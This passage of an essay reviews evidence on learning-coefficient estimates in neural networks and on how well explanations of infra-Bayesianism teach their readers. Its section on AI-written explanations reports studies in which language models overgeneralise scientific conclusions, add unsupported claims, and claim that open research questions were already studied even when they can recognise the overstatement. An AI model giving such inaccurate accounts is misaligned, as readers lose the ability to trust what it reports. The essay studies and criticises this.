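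The ResNet result is some of the best evidence that low learning coefficients go with good generalisation in a real network. But it is only a correlation across a few training settings. Nobody knows ResNet18's true coefficients, so the estimates are useful only for comparing similar networks.

Even for linear networks, the check was looser than it seemed. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) pointed out that the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best settings, while the test had used randomly generated ones. They constructed settings whose exact coefficient they could calculate and tried five samplers. All five could produce unbiased estimates at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many runs broke down numerically at the step sizes that gave the right average. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over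 a wider range.

Failures are also easier to spot with that version, because it returns an obvious error or an absurd number when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a wrong answer that looks plausible. Lakkapragada also had to tune SGLD before it was numerically stable. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned sampler for its transformers.

No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers converges in such a landscape. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that the usual guarantees rest on conditions that fail for linear networks with more than one layer, and they list explaining the method's success as an open problem. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact method for any polynomial in two variables, but researchers who want the coefficient of a language model have to rely on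 a sampler.

### Ten stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate through the training of two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to work out a linear rule from examples in its input.

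The researchers smoothed the curve of the estimated coefficient, marked the points where it briefly levelled off, and treated these as boundaries between stages. Each model had five stages. They then looked for changes in what each model did and how it did it.

| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0–900 | predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token |
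| Text | 900–6,500 | learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
| Text | 6,500–8,500 | forms components that attend to the previous token |
| Text | 8,500–17,000 | forms components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text |
| Text | after 17,000 | nothing found |
| Linear rule | 0–1,000 | learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Linear rule | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
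| Linear rule | 40,000–126,000 | copes less well with unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Linear rule | 126,000–320,000 | the same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Linear rule | after 320,000 | nothing found |

Training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the linear-rule model, simple summaries of the loss's curvature didn't show clear boundaries. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no advance knowledge of what a network is learning. However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and a transformer changes in many ways during training. A useful check would be to run the same search between randomly placed boundaries and count the changes it finds.

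The link to Watanabe's theorems is also loose, as Hoogland and colleagues state. In the free energy formula, the posterior jumps and the coefficient rises as the number of data points grows, whereas in the experiment the coefficient falls during several stages as training time grows. They call the comparison with Bayesian learning an analogy and say that fully explaining the falling stages is an open problem. They suspect that the normalisation weights are part of the reason in the linear-rule model, because the output stops depending on many parameters when those weights vanish. Strictly, the coefficient isn't defined for a network in the middle of training, because the network is not at a minimum, but the estimator gave stable values there when the pull back to w* was strong enough.

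Carroll's plain-language companion post leaves out some of this caution. It summarises the paper as showing that learning from context emerges in discrete stages, and that these stages can be discovered in a "model- and data-agnostic way". The paper presents two case studies, says not to expect every transformer to develop this way, and leaves the question of cause to future work.

*Patterning* (2026) begins to address that question by choosing training data to reach a target coefficient. It argues that, among solutions with equal loss, the coefficient determines which algorithm the posterior favours. A successful intervention of this kind would be better evidence than a coincidence of timing, though it would still depend on gradient descent favouring the same solutions as the posterior.

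### A billion parameters

By 2026 researchers had applied these estimates to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but without an independent account of what was happening inside them. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied one for Pythia-1B, a model released with 154 snapshots of its training. They had the model complete strings of nested brackets and identified 26 of its 144 components as the circuit for this task by disabling and altering components, without using any geometry. They then measured the local geometry of all 144.

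They first found that, under the standard estimator's usual settings, the random walk left the neighbourhood of the trained network. It moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to keep the walk nearby outweighed the effect of the loss, so the result mostly reflected the pull.

Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples within a region where the predictions hardly changed. There, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate. At the setting where they compared the two, the correction for anything beyond curvature, including quartic valleys like w⁴, was typically about 0.03 per cent. At this scale, the slogan about broad valleys is a fairly good description of what the estimator measures. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about curvature in the linear-rule model, because that test used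 crude summaries, while Ji and colleagues used the whole range of curvatures in every component.

The estimate didn't settle on a value either. If the sampler could reach the limit in Watanabe's definition, making it more sensitive to loss should eventually stop changing the estimate. In Pythia-1B, a hundredfold increase in sensitivity at the high end of the range multiplied the curvature part of the estimate by about 16. Each increase brought in more directions with slightly weaker curvature, and no gap in curvature marked where to stop counting. For this model and task, a reported coefficient depends heavily on the sampler's settings.

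The estimates still contained some information about the circuit. Ji and colleagues ranked the components by estimated coefficient and by how much the predictions changed when they disabled each one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature and changes in its importance had a median correlation of 0.51. This was largely because both followed a trend across the whole model, as matching each component's curvature with the typical component's importance instead of its own gave 0.50.

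## How can anyone tell whether an explanation has conveyed the mathematics?

Hardly anyone has tried to measure what readers learn from explanations of singular learning theory or the other three programmes. The direct evidence is one contest and some forum threads, and the only proper experiments are on other subjects.

### A prize for explaining infra-Bayesianism

In spring 2023, Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and other people added $980. His announcement, *$500 Bounty/Contest*, included a three-paragraph sample in which the agent plays a game against an adversary whose gains are the agent's losses. The adversary chooses the environment and may choose at random, which is why the theory uses convex sets. Wentworth wanted someone to translate the theory's main definitions and results in this way and ignore the measure theory.

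Nobody did quite that. He gave three quarters of the money, $1,110, to Matolcsi for the non-technical explanation. Wentworth called it the best conceptual account he had seen, and the only introduction whose framing differed much from the original. He also noted that it used no mathematics and didn't connect its concepts to any.

This result shows very little by the three-part test (truth, visible conditions, right answers in new cases). Wentworth reported that he now had a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and roughly why. But he was learning the theory from the entries he was judging, so he wasn't well placed to notice a mistake in them. An explanation that leaves out the theorems can't show readers the conditions under which they hold, and the contest didn't ask anyone to work out a new case.

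Wentworth's own sample shows why a new case would have helped. Kosoy had told him that the game-theoretic view basically works, but the sample leaves out the prior over laws. Someone who knew only the sample might let the adversary choose any environment that any of the agent's laws allows. They would then wrongly conclude that the bird that gives 90 per cent probability to a law permitting anything has no reason to step on lever 1.

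The prize was small, so the lack of a full entry doesn't show that a game-theoretic explanation is impossible. Wentworth once spent two months explaining a result of his own. If an entry took that long, someone sure of winning the whole $1,480 would earn about $37 a working day. He admitted that $500 probably wouldn't pay for the effort.

### Readers who tried to restate the theory

A year earlier, Demski had instead tried to hire someone who fully understood the mathematics and could explain it again from the ground up (*[Closed] Job Offering*). Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with an online community of category theorists, describing the aim as a textbook, exercises and similar resources. The advertisement led to a hire.

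Demski had met several people who "bounced off" the existing posts, and was tempted to think that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to apply the ideas confidently in his own work. His account is rare evidence about the third part of the test, and it comes from a specialist.

One reader's wrong guess about what an inframeasure is exposed two gaps in the knowledge of the person who corrected it. After reading the advertisement and returning to the original posts, the reader still couldn't explain the term in words, and guessed that it might be an ordinary Bayesian model whose possibilities were themselves Bayesian agents with incompatible priors, so that one could "update on your updates". Someone replied with the usual summary about sets of distributions and the worst case,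 but had forgotten why an agent can't just update every distribution in the set. Kosoy supplied the reason and corrected a claim in the reply about which part of the theory was new.

Another reader asked whether beta and gamma distributions, two standard families in statistics, are infradistributions. This would make a good test question. Each single distribution counts, but only trivially, as a set with one member. A whole family doesn't count because it isn't convex. For example, a mixture of two beta distributions is usually not a beta distribution.

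Similar attempts followed a 28-page guide to infra-Bayesianism, which its author thought might have qualified as a minimal entry for Wentworth's prize. The guide assumes some topology and measure theory. One reader who knew neither subject couldn't follow the guide or the original posts, and asked whether the heavy mathematics was necessary. In this reader's summary, the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, rules out those it sees are impossible, and chooses according to the worst of the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong in the way that "a quantum computer checks every answer at once" is wrong, but didn't know what was missing.

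The summary leaves out, among other things, what the agent should do when an observation doesn't eliminate any hypotheses. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, learning that the drawn ball isn't yellow doesn't rule out any mix of black and yellow balls.

A second reader wrote a short pitch for the theory and invited corrections. It describes someone who is at least 10 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and at least 75 per cent confident that it won't. This person would accept odds of 9 to 1 on rain, or odds of 1 to 3 on no rain, but neither side of a bet in between. The arithmetic is right, since each accepted bet breaks even at the lowest probability the person allows. A reply called the pitch approximately correct as motivation. The pitch doesn't cover updating or the prior, but anyone can check the rest because it contains numbers.

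Agreement between readers is much weaker evidence. The guide's author expected readers to know why no sensible measure of length can assign a length to every set of numbers between 0 and 1. When someone asked why, another participant sketched a proof that puts two numbers in the same group if they differ by a fraction. The sketch wrongly assumed that if every group had length zero, the whole interval would too. Lengths have to add up only when the sets can be listed as first, second, third and so on, and there are too many groups to list.

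A reader who was puzzled by the sketch proposed grouping numbers that differ by an *irrational* amount. The other participant agreed that this would also work, and their friendly exchange ended there. The proposal fails because numbers can't be grouped this way. Both 0.1 and 0.2 differ from √2/2 by an irrational amount, so they would belong in its group, but they differ from each other by a fraction. The standard proof picks one number from each of the original groups and shifts the resulting set by every fraction in turn.

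### One page, or the prerequisites first?

Many of these readers wanted something shorter. One asked for a single page that would get people interested, and another asked for an explanation using only the most common words. A commenter on the job advertisement asked for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, as a middle ground between the informal summaries and the original posts.

A short explanation can still be hard to understand. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, explains the theory in a few sentences. One of them states that infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions. This is correct, but it helps only readers who already know what a credal set is.

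Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* begins with the motivation, moves on to ordinary reinforcement learning, and only then introduces the new theory. One post, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the prerequisites. In one of its examples, an agent that goes left on its first move stays in heaven forever, and one that goes right stays in hell. Gelb then gives this world a probability of 40 per cent, and a world with the directions reversed 60 per cent. A reader who has followed the definitions can work out that the agent should go right, because that carries a 40 per cent risk of hell instead of 60. Gelb also invites readers who already understand a certain formula to skip the example that explains it, which gives them a small check on their understanding.

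The longer route has gaps too. Gelb's proof that a best policy exists cites Tychonoff's theorem, a result in topology, so the reader who got lost in topology would have to take that step on trust.

Nobody has compared the two remedies on readers, and they probably suit different people. A mathematician who commented on the job advertisement had tried to understand the theory, given up, and couldn't tell whether it was worth more time. One good page might be enough to answer that question. Demski already thought the theory was promising but lacked fluency, which people usually get by working through cases.

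### What the call for distillers produced

Wentworth's 2022 appeal led to more explanations. A forum member who later reviewed the appeal thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and admitted to flinching at posts with "distillation" in the title. Explaining a theory well takes skill, and most of the new explainers were beginners who wrote up a theory as part of learning it. That was a reasonable way to learn, but it lowered the average quality of the explanations. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, but contests and training programmes mostly produced distillations.

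This is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have checked it by grading a sample of the posts. It fits an earlier remark by a commenter on the original appeal, who had spent much of five months on an explanation and said they had probably learned more from writing it than anyone would from reading it. If the impression is right, many of these pieces mainly benefited the people who wrote them.

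*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week course, planned for September 2022, to train better explainers. It was designed for three to five groups of three or four people, each group with a facilitator. Participants would spend the first two weeks forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and which techniques achieve it, the next three weeks studying a piece of research and writing it up, and the last week reviewing how well their hypothesis had worked. The organisers compared this process to the scientific method.

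The comparison is generous, because the plan never has an outside reader try to use the finished piece. Participants would discuss drafts with one another and then judge their own success. One applicant found the start too theoretical and suggested that everyone write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. Participants would then at least have had feedback on real writing before they settled on a theory of how to write. The announcement predates the trial, so it contains no results.

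### Testing a reader

A teacher who sees a confused face can try again, but the author of a written explainer has to find the confusions in advance. One commenter on a list of work that Wentworth wanted others to distil suggested sitting beside someone from the intended audience, or joining them on a video call, and asking them to think aloud as they read. The commenter strongly suspected that this was an easy improvement that nobody was making. Another forum user imagined a market in which testers pay the students who do best at a skill, and students pay for the explanations that helped them. The user recognised that an explainer could bribe a tester to set questions that suit one explanation.

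No published study appears to have tested readers of any explainer of the four theories. The closest model is *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), which deals with undergraduate mathematics. It uses AI to translate written proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and links each written step to its checked version. A reader can pick a number and watch the proof work on it, or pick one that violates an assumption and see which step fails. The Cartoon Guide lacks a similar panel, in which someone adds □C → C as an axiom and C still doesn't follow.

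Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and a chatbot, then answered questions from memory. A grader who didn't know which method the student had used for each answer gave average scores of 2.59 out of 3 for the tool and 1.67 for the proof and chatbot. The students did about equally well with either method at putting scrambled proof steps back in order, so that exercise alone would not have shown the difference.

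One of the theorems is that the product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus 1, is always a perfect square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 is 25. The students had to say how the theorem might generalise, which tests whether they know why it holds or only remember it. After using the chatbot, they typically still added 1, while after using the tool they typically recognised that the added number has to change with the spacing. With numbers two apart, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 is 105. Adding 1 gives 106, which isn't a square, but adding 16 gives 121, which is 11².

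The study is small, and its proofs are far simpler than anything in infra-Bayesianism. An instructor also strongly preferred the descriptions of proofs that students gave after using the tool, but this is less convincing because the tool displays worked formulas and the instructor valued precise notation. Kambhamettu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which students liked a set of annotated proof videos called e-Proofs, but the videos didn't measurably improve their comprehension. Praise in a comment thread, or a prize from a grateful reader, is therefore weak evidence that an explanation worked.

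Someone could run the same kind of test on the four theories with few new questions. Questions about Yudkowsky's proof that 2 = 1, the urn, and the bird with two laws have definite answers, and each would catch a particular misreading. The tester would need readers who hadn't seen the answers, and a second group with a different explainer for comparison.

### Explanations written by AI models

Many readers can now ask an AI model for an explanation at any level. No published study appears to have tested model-written explanations of any of the four theories, so the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

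Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original science and medical papers to see whether conclusions had become broader, for example when a result about some patients became one about patients in general. Three of the ten models broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

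Asking for accuracy often made the results worse. With medical abstracts, the instruction raised DeepSeek's rate from 26 to 67 per cent, though it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 11 to 4. The equivalent mistake in mathematics would be to omit "for all sufficiently large n", or the requirement that the digits of pi be pseudorandom. An explanation with such an omission would fail the second part of the test, and the reader would have no way to notice.

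Those models are old, but current ones have a related problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether 40 research questions from newly accepted papers had already been studied. The models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper covered all, or all but one, of a question's main parts. Of these claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

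The models could usually recognise the overstatement but made it anyway. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, yet their ordinary answers departed further from that judgment. Telling a model to state its judgment first raised the share of answers that plainly called an open question open from 52 per cent to only 63, while building the answer from separate checks raised it to 92. Someone who wants a model to explain a theorem could copy this method by asking for the explanation and then, in a fresh session, having the model compare each sentence with the theorem's original statement. Zyskind didn't test the method for that purpose, and the study used AI models as the readers who interpreted the answers.

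Models also add claims that their sources don't support. *Faithful by Design* (2026) graded model-written summaries of clinical trials for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 3, and unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims than summaries for other audiences, probably because plain language requires more paraphrase. Analogies used to explain mathematics carry the same risk, as the comparison between logical induction and a prediction market shows.

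*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that models explaining proofs often cover the routine steps exhaustively and pass quickly over the new ones. It suggests this is because routine steps appear far more often in the training data, and argues that mathematicians should explain AI-found results themselves. Human authors do this too, though. A commenter on Wentworth's appeal complained that 90 per cent of most written proofs is obvious, and that nothing highlights the 10 per cent that makes the proof work. In the proof of Löb's theorem, line 8 most needs highlighting.

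### What a proof checker can certify

The proof checker Lean would have rejected both versions of the argument about lengths. It accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, and the theorem's formal statement must include its conditions. Lean could therefore help with the first two parts of the test by giving explainers an exact statement to compare with their own.

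Even so, readers need to look carefully at what the computer has checked. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a machine learning paper, reports that Lean verified all five of its theoretical results. Some standard facts weren't yet in Lean's mathematical library, so the formal version assumes them as axioms, and Lean checked only the reasoning that connects them. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library for mathematical finance, lists 804 results and marks 19 of them as proving less than the theorems they are named after. All 19 pass because Lean checks a proof against its formal statement, not its name.

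Bailitis's computer-checkable proof covers Löb's theorem itself, but no formal version of logical induction, infra-Bayesianism or singular learning theory appears to exist. The closest is probably *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library, but its "SLT" stands for *statistical* learning theory, an older subject that includes classical guarantees about learning from samples.

Even a complete library would not check the English. Lean can accept a proof of Löb's theorem while the explanation printed next to it wrongly states that an agent may trust only weaker reasoners. To find out whether a reader believes this, someone has to ask them whether the greenhouse agent could approve a far cleverer successor that can only open and close a vent.
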